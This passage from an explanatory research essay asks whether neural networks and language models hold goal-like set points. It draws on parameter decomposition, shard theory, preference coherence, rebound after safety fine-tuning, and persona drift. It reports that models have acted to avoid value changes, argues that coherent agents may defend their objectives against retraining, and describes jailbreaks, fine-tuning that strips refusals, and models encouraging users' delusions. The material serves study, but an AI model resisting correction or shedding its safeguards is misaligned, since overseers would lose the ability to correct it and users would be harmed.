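where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with *g* = 1 stays intact, while one with *g* = 0 may shrink by any amount. Training penalizes changes in the output and also penalizes high values of *g*, so a subcomponent should get a high *g* only if the network really uses it. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier artificial networks and in two harder ones that had defeated its predecessor.

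Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the decomposition method to language models. They first trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a special token appeared twice, and the model had to predict the token that had followed its first appearance. The expected solution is to mark the token that came after the special one, then copy it. The decomposition found this circuit, with one subcomponent in each of five of the six matrices and eleven in the sixth, which carries the identity of the token to copy.

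They then decomposed GPT-2-small, an early public language model, using only two sentences, which were about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods played. Suppressing one or two subcomponents in the first layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete and hardly affected the other. The edited model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit had removed a link from the athlete to the sport but not everything the model knew about either.

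### Why removal by an adversary is a stricter test

If a network doesn't use certain parts on an input, removing any combination of them should not change the output. Removing parts at random is only a weak test of this. For example, a decomposition might mark 100 parts as unneeded for some input when half of them each add 1 to an output and the other half each subtract 1.

| Removal | Change in output |
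| --- | --- |
| All 100 parts | 0 |
| A random fraction of each part | typically about 3 |
| Only the 50 parts that subtract | 50 |

Removing everything hides the mistake completely, because the parts cancel. Random removal reveals only a little of it, since most of the errors still cancel. An adversarial search for the most damaging combination reveals the full error. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds such a search to the training. At each step, the search adjusts the removals to do as much harm as possible, and the decomposition is trained to withstand them.

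They also describe a fake decomposition that shows why combinations of components matter. It has one component for each training example, which reproduces the network's output on that example and is supposedly unneeded on all others. A final component makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition needs only one component per input, but it is just a lookup table and reveals nothing about how the network works. It fails when some of the components for other examples stay switched on, because they interfere.

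Complete resistance to an adversary may be too strict a requirement. If each part in the table added or subtracted only 0.01, an adversary could still shift the output by 0.5, even though no single part did anything of interest. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring enough resistance to cover the removals researchers are likely to make in practice, but they have no firm rule for how much is enough.

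### A language model in ten thousand parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. They split its 24 weight matrices into 9,972 subcomponents that the model used at least occasionally. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, mattered for each token.

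Many of the subcomponents had a recognizable role. One responded to forms of the verb "to be" and similar verbs, and another to words about position in time. The number in use stayed nearly the same when the method had up to four times as many available, which suggests that it wasn't making ever finer distinctions just to use them all.

The model's *attention* layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has six parallel *heads*, and each head weights earlier tokens by comparing numbers from two matrices, the query matrix and the key matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues traced attention to recent tokens to a pair of subcomponents, one in each matrix, that acted through several heads at once. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the others had little effect. Researchers would normally have treated a single head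 in the second layer as the mechanism, because it attended mainly to the previous token. A search for a goal that examined one head or neuron at a time could likewise miss a goal spread across several.

The decomposition is only approximately right. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents that it marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after a tenth of its training. The decomposition's resistance to the adversary was also limited, because some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents matter a great deal. The researchers measured the damage from removing them by KL divergence, which is zero when two models predict identical probabilities and grows as the predictions differ. The divergence was 0.83 after the adversary had taken 20 steps to refine its removals, but 40.2 after 320 steps.

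### Edits made by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues then edited one subcomponent to change how the model completes emoticons. A colon can begin a smiling face, ":)", or a surprised one, ":o", but it has many other uses, so linking every colon to "o" would have spoiled ordinary text. They found several subcomponents in the third layer that responded to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They kept the read direction of one of these subcomponents and replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of "o".

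After the edit, the model tended to predict "o" after a colon that opened an emoticon, as intended. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit's side effects with those of LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small low-rank matrix to the weights. They measured unwanted changes in the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and in text at large. LoRA trained on ten examples did less damage than the hand edit near emoticons, but not in text at large. LoRA trained on 947 examples did less damage in both. They call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

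*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a post from the company Goodfire, describes a later experiment that made an even smaller edit to the same model. Fine-tuning a single number, the multiplier on one subcomponent associated with German, reduced the model's predictions of German text to chance. The more effective setting was negative, which reversed the subcomponent's effect. About four German tokens of training were enough, compared with 32 for LoRA. The post notes that this comparison favors the edit, because the decomposition had already used plenty of German text.

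The edit also left French and Spanish almost unchanged, although the training had protected only English. It damaged Italian, apparently because the subcomponent was less specific to German than its label implied. An earlier attempt with 16 subcomponents had often ruined the other languages. The author then read the labels, saw that most concerned foreign languages in general, and dropped all but one of the subcomponents. This is the best argument for decomposition as an editing tool, because the labels let a person notice and avoid a likely side effect.

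In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduced the computation needed by decomposing only the parts of the weights that the network uses on a chosen set of inputs, leaving the rest as one large remainder. They applied this to a 12-layer model and two lines of code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". After they swapped the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents, the model gave each line the other's completion. Its predictions for most other text hardly changed, even where it would have predicted "np" or "pd" for some other reason.

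Swapping is a demanding check because the decomposition's training doesn't reward it. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that they tried only these two pairs, and they note that short memorized phrases are easier to edit than general knowledge.

### How far this is from finding a goal

These edits changed what a model does after certain inputs, or removed an ability. In control terms, removing a model's ability to use German is more like disabling an effector than moving a set point. An edit that retargeted an agent would have to change its choices in many situations at once.

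A goal may also be hard to separate because it is always in use. Decomposition works by finding parts that most inputs don't need. In a forum discussion under the post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reply apparently written by one of the developers says the method would have trouble telling apart many circuits in the same layer if all of them operated on every token. A preference that influences an agent's every move could be hard to separate for the same reason. However, the method did find the subcomponents behind attention to recent tokens, even though they were important on more than 96% of tokens.

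Even a perfect list of parts might not include the target. For the one-neuron controller, the list would consist of *b* and *w*, and a reader would still have to know that their ratio matters. (The two 2025 methods treat constants such as *b* as one part that is always active, rather than splitting them up.) Researchers could likewise have listed every kernel in the Sokoban network without noticing that the network favors short routes.

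Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. Their diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. The diagrams leave out how the parts combine when a neuron applies its final function, and a balance between opposing influences may arise at that step.

Redundancy is another problem, which Vigouroux and Sharkey raise for all such methods. If either of two mechanisms is enough to lead an agent to the cheese, a decomposition may keep one and treat the other as unneeded. The agent would then still go to the cheese after someone edited the first mechanism.

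Scale is a large obstacle, though perhaps the least fundamental one. The models that researchers have decomposed this way are about the size of GPT-2-small, which is tiny by current standards. As a possible shortcut, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by decomposing only the weight difference that fine-tuning produces. This would leave fewer parts to examine, but it would reveal only what fine-tuning had changed.

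### A test with a known target

Researchers have recovered several things they already knew, including the mechanisms of small artificial networks and the two-step copying circuit. The backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues planted come closest to a target, because the researchers had chosen the hidden behaviour and could check whether their method identified it. But a model that writes about whales after a trigger isn't necessarily holding anything steady. A method would recover a target in the sense used for governors and body temperature only if it identified a value that the network actively maintains.

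Such an experiment would take fairly little compute. One team could train 20 small networks to control the temperature of a simulated room, each with a target drawn at random between 10 and 30 °C. The networks would not receive the target as an input, and they would have several layers, so that the target could depend on many weights. The team would train them in both hot and cold weather and keep only those with a high loop gain, whose rooms settle very close to the target.

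A second team would receive the finished weights and a sample of sensor readings, but no earlier versions of the networks or record of where the rooms settled. It would have to name each target to within 1 °C. Guessing would succeed about twice in 20 attempts. Some of the networks should be controls trained on the same readings but rewarded for something else, such as producing a fixed amount of heat. For these, the correct answer would be that there is no target.

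Anyone could find an ordinary target by running the network and waiting, so the test should also include targets that are harder to observe. A few networks could have a second target that applies only when the air is extremely humid, a condition missing from the second team's sample. This target would be especially hard to find by decomposition, because the weights behind it would make no difference on the sampled inputs and the method would tend to leave them in the remainder. A third team could receive the same networks before and after training on the second target, which would show how much of any success depends on having both versions.

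Finally, the second team would have to move each target to a value chosen by the first, without further training. The first team would then run the edited networks in both hot and cold weather, because in mild weather alone it might miss an edit that had also weakened the correction.

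## Are learned values a balance among competing heuristics?

An agent can seem to pursue one goal even if its network contains no single target, because several simple influences on its choices may add up to the same behaviour. According to *shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, the values of people and of many trained networks arise in this way. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that is active in certain contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile, which activates a person's reward system and so strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Similar thoughts then become more likely in similar situations.

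### What reward does during training

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained agents usually don't try to get reward, although researchers often describe them that way. He calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

REINFORCE, one of the training methods he discusses, shows what reward does. Suppose an agent goes to some cheese with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is a weight, and otherwise goes to a corner. If it goes to the cheese and earns a reward, the training program raises *z* by

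learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of going to the cheese).

With a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of 1 and a probability of 50%, *z* rises by 0.05 and the probability becomes about 51%. At a probability of 99%, the same reward raises *z* by only 0.001. Reward appears in this rule only as a multiplier. The network doesn't need to receive reward as an input, and reward is not used after training.

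Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of such methods in general. These methods make an action more likely in a given kind of situation by changing any weights that affect its probability, including weights that had made it less likely.

Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so training mostly strengthens its responses to those. Turner sees no reason why the robot would want to press the button, even if it later learns what the button does. He also argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward. If reaching a goal always earns the reward, and the goal is the only red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red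 objects as for reaching goals.

Critics reply that as training tasks become more varied, fewer features accompany reward in all of them, so an agent that aims at reward itself gains an advantage. This reply is stronger for language models, because their pretraining data includes text about reward. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022, though he still doubts it will become their main motive.

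Some theorems guarantee that a learner will maximise reward. In value iteration, a large reward anywhere raises the estimated value of the places next to it, then of the places next to those, until the effect reaches the agent. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the agent would set off to get it. Turner points out that such guarantees require more exploration than any real agent could survive. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with him, holding that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The choice of algorithm matters because a program that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction has predicted reward as its target, whereas Turner's essay concerns methods that adjust actions directly.

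### How shards make a decision

Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, describes how a shard might grow in a baby. A lollipop happens to reach the baby's tongue, and the sugar triggers a reward. The reward strengthens whatever the brain was doing just before, such as reaching for a bright red disk. If crying brings lollipops within reach, crying becomes linked to the reaching, and the two form a larger shard that works in more situations.

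When several shards are active, each makes some plans more likely and others less likely. Shard theory doesn't specify how these effects combine, so any worked example has to choose a rule. Here, an agent in a maze follows whichever of two pulls is stronger. The pull towards cheese at a distance of *d* steps is

3 − 0.5*d*,

and the pull towards a corner is always 1. The two are equal at *d* = 4. The agent goes to the cheese if it is nearer than that and to the corner if it is further away.

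Suppose researchers test this agent in sets of mazes of different sizes. In each set, the cheese is equally likely to be at any distance from zero up to some maximum.

| Greatest distance to the cheese | Share of mazes in which the agent goes to the cheese |
| --- | --- |
| 5 steps | 80% |
| 8 steps | 50% |
| 20 steps | 20% |
| 40 steps | 10% |

Researchers would say that the agent wants cheese if they used only the smallest mazes, or the corner if they used only the largest, even though the weights are the same in every row. The real maze network that Mini and colleagues studied was less predictable, but its choices also depended on distances.

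The agent can also fail a release test. When it is 5 steps from the cheese, the cheese pulls with a strength of 0.5 and the agent heads for the corner. If someone moves the agent 2 steps closer and lets go, the pull rises to 1.5 and grows with each step, so the agent continues to the cheese. Like the passive system with two resting values described earlier, the agent has a tipping point.

### The balance in training and the balance in each decision

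The table shows a balance between two fixed pulls in each decision. Training may reach a separate balance when it sets the strengths of those pulls. The two balances differ in the way that the glucose level at one moment differs from the number of beta cells, which is the result of months of growth and loss.

Suppose training adds 0.02 to the corner pull whenever going to the corner earns a reward, and removes 1% of the pull after every maze. Many training programs shrink weights slightly in this way, which is called weight decay. If the corner earns a reward in half of the mazes, the pull gains 0.01 per maze on average. It settles at a strength of 1, where decay also removes 0.01 per maze. The cheese pull stays as before.

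| Share of training mazes in which the corner earns a reward | Corner pull | Distance at which the agent switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.5 | 5 steps |
| 50% | 1.0 | 4 steps |
| 75% | 1.5 | 3 steps |

The mix of training mazes therefore determines the switching distance, although no single weight stores it. The switching distance stays fixed after training, but the mix of new mazes still determines how often the agent goes to the cheese.

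The order of events can matter too. During the maze network's training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so heading for either the cheese or the corner tended to earn a reward. Suppose the two pulls have constant strengths apart from the effects of training, both always lead to reward, and training strengthens only the pull that the agent followed. The stronger pull then settles at 0.02/0.01 = 2, and the weaker one fades to zero. A slight difference in starting strength determines which pull remains, so two agents with the same training rewards can end up with different values.

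Real training may not reach such a balance. It may end too early, or its updates may become tiny once the agent reliably earns the reward, as in the REINFORCE example. The strengths then stay wherever they happen to be.

### When context reveals a conflict

If values are settling points, they should depend on the context, the training history and the mix of situations. But an agent with a single objective also behaves differently in different contexts. It might value the cheese at 3, subtract 0.5 for each step towards it, and value the corner at 1 after subtracting for the steps there. It would then make the same choice at any decision point as the agent with two pulls, so this is another case where the same equation describes two mechanisms.

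The difference can appear over several steps. Suppose the agent with two pulls starts 5 steps from the cheese and heads for the corner. Its route takes it one step further from the cheese and then closer, so after 4 moves it is 3 steps away. The cheese now has the stronger pull, so the agent turns towards it and eats it after 7 steps in total. An agent that planned the whole trip with one objective wouldn't do this, because it could have reached the same cheese in 5 steps.

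The usual argument that capable agents will become coherent is based on this kind of waste. In the textbook example, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It would pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with, but less money. An agent that can notice such losses has a reason to resolve its conflicts, and the result would look more and more like one consistent objective.

The same agent would also have a reason to protect that objective. If it plans to make diamonds and foresees that further training will make it care about something else, it can predict that fewer diamonds will result, and choose a different plan. In control terms, its values would then be a controlled variable and its actions the effector. Values that began as a settling point could become a defended target, and an effort test could detect the change.

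### Bargaining and reflection

Shard theorists accept much of this argument. Turner expects many agents made of shards to end up with something close to a single objective, because their shards would all achieve more if they stopped interfering with each other. He imagines an AI that stays to look at a nearby diamond and misses a brief chance to acquire a hundred others. It could have acquired the hundred first and then come back to look. He calls the agreement that removes such conflicts a *values handshake*.

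Udell describes the process as bargaining, though only among large shards that can plan. The smallest shards are simple circuits that trigger a fixed sequence of actions. In one of his examples, someone turns down a place at a top law school for fear of becoming more selfish. Their other values outweigh the selfish one now, before years of corporate law can strengthen it. Similarly, most people avoid heroin even though they know it would strongly activate their reward system, because they can foresee the harm to everything else they care about. When bargaining works badly, a person may alternate between avoiding bars and drinking heavily, depending on whether anything nearby reminds them of alcohol. If it worked perfectly, the person would behave roughly as if maximising a blend of all their values.

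On this account, moral reflection is a search for one rule that satisfies every major shard in the situations where that shard is active. Udell points out that this leaves the rule undetermined everywhere else. For example, "go to cheese within 4 steps" and "go to cheese in small rooms" might lead to the same action in every maze the agent knows, but to opposite actions in a large hall.

This matters for Turner's proposal to train an AI to value diamonds, which he offered as a simpler case than human values. In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, the AI researcher Nate Soares objects that only some of the AI's shards would concern diamonds, and he sees no argument that reflection would lead it to maximise diamonds. Turner replies that his proposal covers this when it describes how the AI keeps its values from drifting and reaches the handshake. He agrees that getting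 the diamond shard to form properly is hard and calls this a main way his plan could fail.

Soares has the stronger argument here. Turner's reply explains why the shards might reach some agreement, but the terms would depend on their relative strengths and on how they handled new situations. This matters in practice because Udell hopes that an AI with only a few humanlike shards would still secure something for humans in the final bargain, and nothing in the bargaining account guarantees that those shards would keep their share.

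The coherence argument also has limits. Resolving a conflict that seldom arises may not be worth the effort, and Turner expects agents to work out consistent policies mainly for situations they expect to meet. A network can't rewrite its own weights in ordinary use, so even if it recognised a conflict and planned around it, the conflicting tendencies would remain.

### Vague shards and human evidence

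Critics say that shard theory lacks a precise definition of a shard and an agreed way to find one in a network. One proposal is to look for shards among the components that parameter decomposition finds. This would give researchers something to count, but the components found so far mostly deal with things like verb forms and emoticons, and it is unclear how to recognise a value among them.

A related complaint is that someone could explain any behaviour by inventing a shard for it. Turner replies that the explanation must also point to past reinforcement in similar situations. This requirement limits the possible explanations for a maze agent whose whole history is on record, but limits them much less for a language model, because almost anything the model does will resemble something in its vast training data.

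Evidence of competition inside a brain doesn't uniquely support shard theory either. Neuroscientists already describe such competition in the lamprey, a jawless fish. Regions of its brain that control fleeing, feeding and other actions send competing signals to a structure called the striatum, and the strongest signal determines what the fish does.

Shard theory also relies heavily on claims about human learning. Udell treats a newborn's cortex as random and attributes its later values to reinforcement, yet twin studies find that genes influence many attitudes. Turner answers that genes could affect how brain regions learn and connect without encoding any particular value. In *Shard theory*, a student project, Bose compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience. He finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but that it neglects top-down influences, which may make learned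 values less tied to one context. Udell says the theory has no good explanation for how adults get better at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long after the event. In 2022 he thought shard theory would probably not work out, but he considered the rival theories poorly supported too.

These objections are weaker against shard theory as an account of artificial networks, because researchers know how training changes a network's weights. But limiting the theory to networks removes some of its support. If people's values form differently, the fact that people avoid heroin is weak evidence that a trained network would leave its reward button alone.

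### Are the preferences of language models coherent?

Small networks provide some evidence for competing influences, including the maze network and perhaps the Craftax agent in *Searching for Goals*.

Experiments on language models published in 2025 gave mixed results. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They fitted a numerical value to each outcome and checked how well these values predicted the choices. Larger models were more consistent, with fewer cycles in which they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the fitted values predicted their choices better. This fits the argument that capable systems become coherent.

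Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested surveys meant to measure a model's cultural values. The results changed with the question format, and a model's answers on some cultural topics poorly predicted its answers on others. Both findings fit the view that preferences depend on context.

Both findings could be true of the same model. For example, a model might score frankness at 3 and comfort at 1, but add 3 to comfort whenever the text looks like a chat. It would always choose frankness in a questionnaire and comfort in a chat, so a study that used only one of these formats would find perfectly coherent preferences.

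Changing a request's format tests a model's coherence better than changing the circumstances. A model with one objective might well comfort a distressed user and be frank with a calm one, but it has no obvious reason to choose differently when the same request appears in a different layout. A shift between layouts may still only mean that the model misread one of them or answered partly at random. Shard theory predicts more specifically that the shift should follow the model's history of rewards.

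Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, rewarding the first for frankness in letters and comfort in chats, and the second for the reverse. They would then give both copies the same new requests, each formatted once as a letter and once as a chat, and state explicitly that the user wants whatever is most useful. If the letter format makes the first copy franker and the second more comforting, and the chat format does the reverse, both have learned to respond to format in ways that the stated purpose doesn't override. If both copies choose the same reply in either format, a single objective is the simpler explanation, at least for those requests.

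## Do language models return to earlier behaviour after retraining?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a small amount of further fine-tuning can undo much of that training. The model may then seem to have returned to its behaviour before the safety training. Passive systems also return to earlier states, so calling that behaviour a set point requires the release, effort and environment tests.

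The controlled variable could be a model's refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it refuses. Fine-tuning moves this rate away from its old value. Stopping the fine-tuning can't show whether the rate would return, because the weights change only during training. A release test therefore needs further training on data that favour neither refusing nor complying. An effort test would look for anything the model does to oppose the training. An environment test would change the training data permanently, continue training until the refusal rate settled, and measure how far it had moved.

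Further training may shift a model's weights back because of how training works, or the model may act in ways that preserve its dispositions. The retraining experiments described below can't involve such action, because they use *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a program adjusts the weights to make a fixed set of example answers more probable. Nothing the model writes affects the updates, so it has no effector, and any return to earlier behaviour must come from the training process and the data.

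### Training forwards and backwards

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to keep the behaviour they learned in pretraining and return to it quickly when later training is reversed. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The study appeared at a leading computational linguistics conference in 2025.

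To test for resistance, they fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights and saved a copy of each after a third, two thirds and all of the data. They then trained later copies on answers from earlier ones, and earlier copies on answers from later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets. The gap was sometimes large (0.227 against 0.323) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). Loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so a lower loss isn't a clean measure of a tendency to return to earlier behaviour.

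To test for rebound, researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either writing positive film reviews or answering safely. They then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. Models that had seen more examples of the desired behaviour showed it more at first, but lost it faster and ended up showing it less than the other models. The decline slowed after the initial drop.

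Any passive system falls faster from a greater height. Ending up lower is more surprising, because in a simple passive system the variable that starts higher stays higher. Something besides the score must have differed between the models. Neither result comes from a release test, because the researchers were pushing the models the other way.

The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models (comparing 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in TinyLlama versions with more pretraining (comparing 2 to 3 trillion tokens). *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to single training examples, and reports that those whose target answers differ most from the model's own predictions do the most to trigger the return to earlier behaviour.

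### Datasets as springs

Ji and colleagues explain elasticity through data compression. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving likely tokens short codes. A token with a predicted probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. Training on several datasets amounts to compressing them together. In their theory, the model's probabilities are averages over the datasets, weighted by each dataset's size.

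From this they derive that when someone adds a small third dataset, the model's compression of the other two worsens at rates inversely proportional to their sizes. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the model's fit to the safety data should worsen roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where dataset size corresponds to stiffness and the change in the model's divergence from each dataset corresponds to stretch. A pull of 10 newtons stretches a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre by 1 cm, and one with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by 1 metre.

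A much simpler case shows what sort of resting place this is. Suppose the pretraining data contain 9,000 replies to harmful requests, of which 5% are refusals, and the safety data contain 1,000, of which 95% are refusals. A model that learns one overall rate from all of them refuses

(9,000 × 5% + 1,000 × 95%)/10,000 = 14%

of the time. That is 9 points from the pretraining rate and 81 from the safety rate, and size times distance is the same on both sides: 9,000 × 9 = 1,000 × 81. With 9,000 safety replies instead of 1,000, the rate would be 50%.

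This is a settling point, because the resting rate depends entirely on how much data pushes it each way, and nothing opposes a change in those amounts. There is no corrector, just as there was none in the cellar surrounded by rock at 20 °C, although both systems could be described as if they had one. Here the pretraining data would be a corrector with a reference of 5% and a gain of 9, since (95 + 9 × 5)/10 is also 14.

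The theory is limited because it treats the model as trained on all the data together, whereas developers put safety training last, when it has far more influence than its share of the data would suggest. It also assumes a particular mathematical form for how common different texts are, which Ji and colleagues consider its main weakness. Their main experiments measured training loss and behaviour, which doesn't directly test the inverse relation to dataset size. They add that cost kept them from checking elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment. The comparison with springs is also imperfect, because a stretched spring moves back as soon as it is released, while a retrained model stays as it is until it is trained further.

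### A replication, and a different explanation

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) reports the same rebound in newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Models trained to answer safely quickly lost this behaviour when retrained on unsafe answers, however long the safety training had lasted. The rebound also occurred towards good behaviour. Some models had become broadly misaligned after training on bad answers, and a few steps of training on good ones removed most of the effect.

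In supervised fine-tuning, each step makes the example answers more likely and the model's present answers less likely. Huang and colleagues accordingly split the change in safety into a driving force, which comes from the data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's present answers. In the simplest version of their formula, the rebound force is

−*s* *C*_safe + (1 − *s*) *C*_unsafe.

Here *s* is the probability of a safe answer, and each *C* measures how concentrated one kind of answer is. *C* is 1 if all answers of that kind continue with the same token, and 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten tokens.

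Suppose *s* is 0.9 and *C*_unsafe is 0.1. The force is −0.89 if the model refuses with one fixed phrase, but −0.08 if its safe answers are spread evenly over ten continuations. This may explain how a model with more safety training could end up less safe, if the extra training also made its answers more uniform.

The formula contains no record of earlier behaviour. The rebound force pushes against whichever kind of answer dominates. When both kinds are equally concentrated, the force is zero at *s* = 0.5, wherever the model started. The full formula also accounts for how training on one example affects others, which could change where the forces balance.

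Huang and colleagues came closest to a release test when they retrained safety-trained models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers not specifically related to safety. Safety fell then too, and it fell faster in models that had learned from more uniform refusals, as the formula predicts. But all the models had already trained on Alpaca before their safety training, so the retraining put them back into an earlier environment, which would return a settling point to its earlier value. The researchers describe their experiments as consistent with the theory, but they did not measure the two forces because they consider it impractical in models of this size.

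A further experiment shows that the return is incomplete. The researchers trained models in one direction, reversed the training until behaviour was close to its original level, and then repeated the first kind of training. Models given more of the first training relearned faster, although all started the last stage with similar scores. Their weights still carried traces of what they had learned after their behaviour had returned. Huang and colleagues argue that Ji and colleagues' account doesn't explain these traces, and warn against judging a model's safety by its behaviour alone.

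### When a model acts to protect its values

In some experiments, language models have acted to avoid having their values changed. If those actions make the change smaller, this is closer to a positive effort test than anything in supervised fine-tuning.

Even if a model acts to avoid training that would change it, that wouldn't show that it stores a target. Suppose a model prefers frank answers and predicts that a certain reply will lead to training that makes it less frank. Its preference for frankness is enough to make it choose another reply. That preference could be in the weights, without any activation that represents how frank the model should be. The model might also be imitating stories about machines that resist their makers, which are common in pretraining text.

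If a model is hard to make less cautious but easy to make more cautious, it has at most a lower limit on caution. Evidence for a defended value would require resistance to change in both directions, and the evidence would be stronger if the resistance grew with the size of the change.

### Drift during a conversation

Chat models can also depart from their usual style and return to it within one conversation, while their weights stay fixed. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, told three models to be either sarcastic or cold and impersonal. They then fed each model 100 prepared scripts of 100 user messages each, and repeated the scripts without any style instruction. Another language model, calibrated on human ratings, scored all 90,000 replies on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the styled replies differed from the default replies to the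 same messages.

| Model | Sarcastic, early turns | Sarcastic, late turns | Cold, early turns | Cold, late turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

All three models moved back towards their defaults, though Gemini's sarcasm hardly faded. Reani and colleagues attribute the movement to defaults that the companies train into their models. But they trimmed long conversations with a sliding window, so the result is evidence of a pull towards those defaults only if the style instruction stayed in the text that the model could read. Even if it did, its influence may have weakened as the conversation grew. If the instruction was cut or lost influence, the models would be expected to return to their defaults without any such pull.

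A model can also leave its default character, the helpful Assistant, without being told to. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Assistant Axis*, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester, with five different prompts for each role. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the Assistant. They call the resulting direction in activation space the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it indicates how close the model is to its default character.

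They then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. The models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Positions further from the Assistant end were associated with more harmful answers to later requests (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

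The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had just moved. So the character seems to follow the current input, much as a lake's level follows rainfall, although each message also reflects the earlier conversation.

In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. It moved far from the Assistant end and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to its usual range and refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. Lu and colleagues interpret this as an "attractor", a state towards which the model tends to move. But ordinary requests also push the model towards the Assistant, and no message is neutral, so one cannot simply stop pushing the model and see whether it returns. *Attractor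 States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) links both drift and attractors to the suggestion that training leaves the Assistant underspecified, like a sketchily written fictional character. On this view, a model without a human partner settles into whichever version of the character training reinforced most.

Statistics can also suggest a pull where there is none. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far models strayed from an assigned task, by comparing their predictions with those of GPT-4.1. The divergence levelled off instead of growing without limit. They fitted the change from one turn to the next as

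change = *a* + *b* × current divergence,

and took a negative *b* as evidence of a restoring force. For Llama-3.1-70B, *b* was −1.05 and the estimated equilibrium 14.8. But suppose the divergence at each turn were a random draw with an average of 15, unrelated to the turn before. The expected change would then be 15 minus the current divergence, so *b* would be −1 with no restoring force at all.

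Another fitted value, −2.44, would make each deviation 1.44 times as large as the last and opposite in sign, so the divergence would not settle at an equilibrium. Reminders of the task lowered the average divergence in simulated customer-service conversations by 6% to 12%, but in the fitted equations they raised the 70B model's equilibrium to 15.7. The evidence that divergence levels off is more convincing than the evidence for the proposed mechanism.

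### A limit on activations

Lu and colleagues also wrote a program to correct the drift. At chosen layers, it measures the model's position along the Assistant Axis. If the position is below a fixed threshold *τ*, the program adds just enough of the Assistant direction to raise it to *τ*. For example, if *τ* is 5, a position of 2 becomes 5 and a position of 7 doesn't change.

The researchers set *τ* at the 25th percentile of positions in 912,000 recorded answers, which is close to the default Assistant's average position. The limit worked best in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, in this case by having it adopt a harmful character. The limit cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. They also replayed conversations in which the models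 had encouraged a user's delusions or isolation, and the models gave more measured replies with the limit in place.

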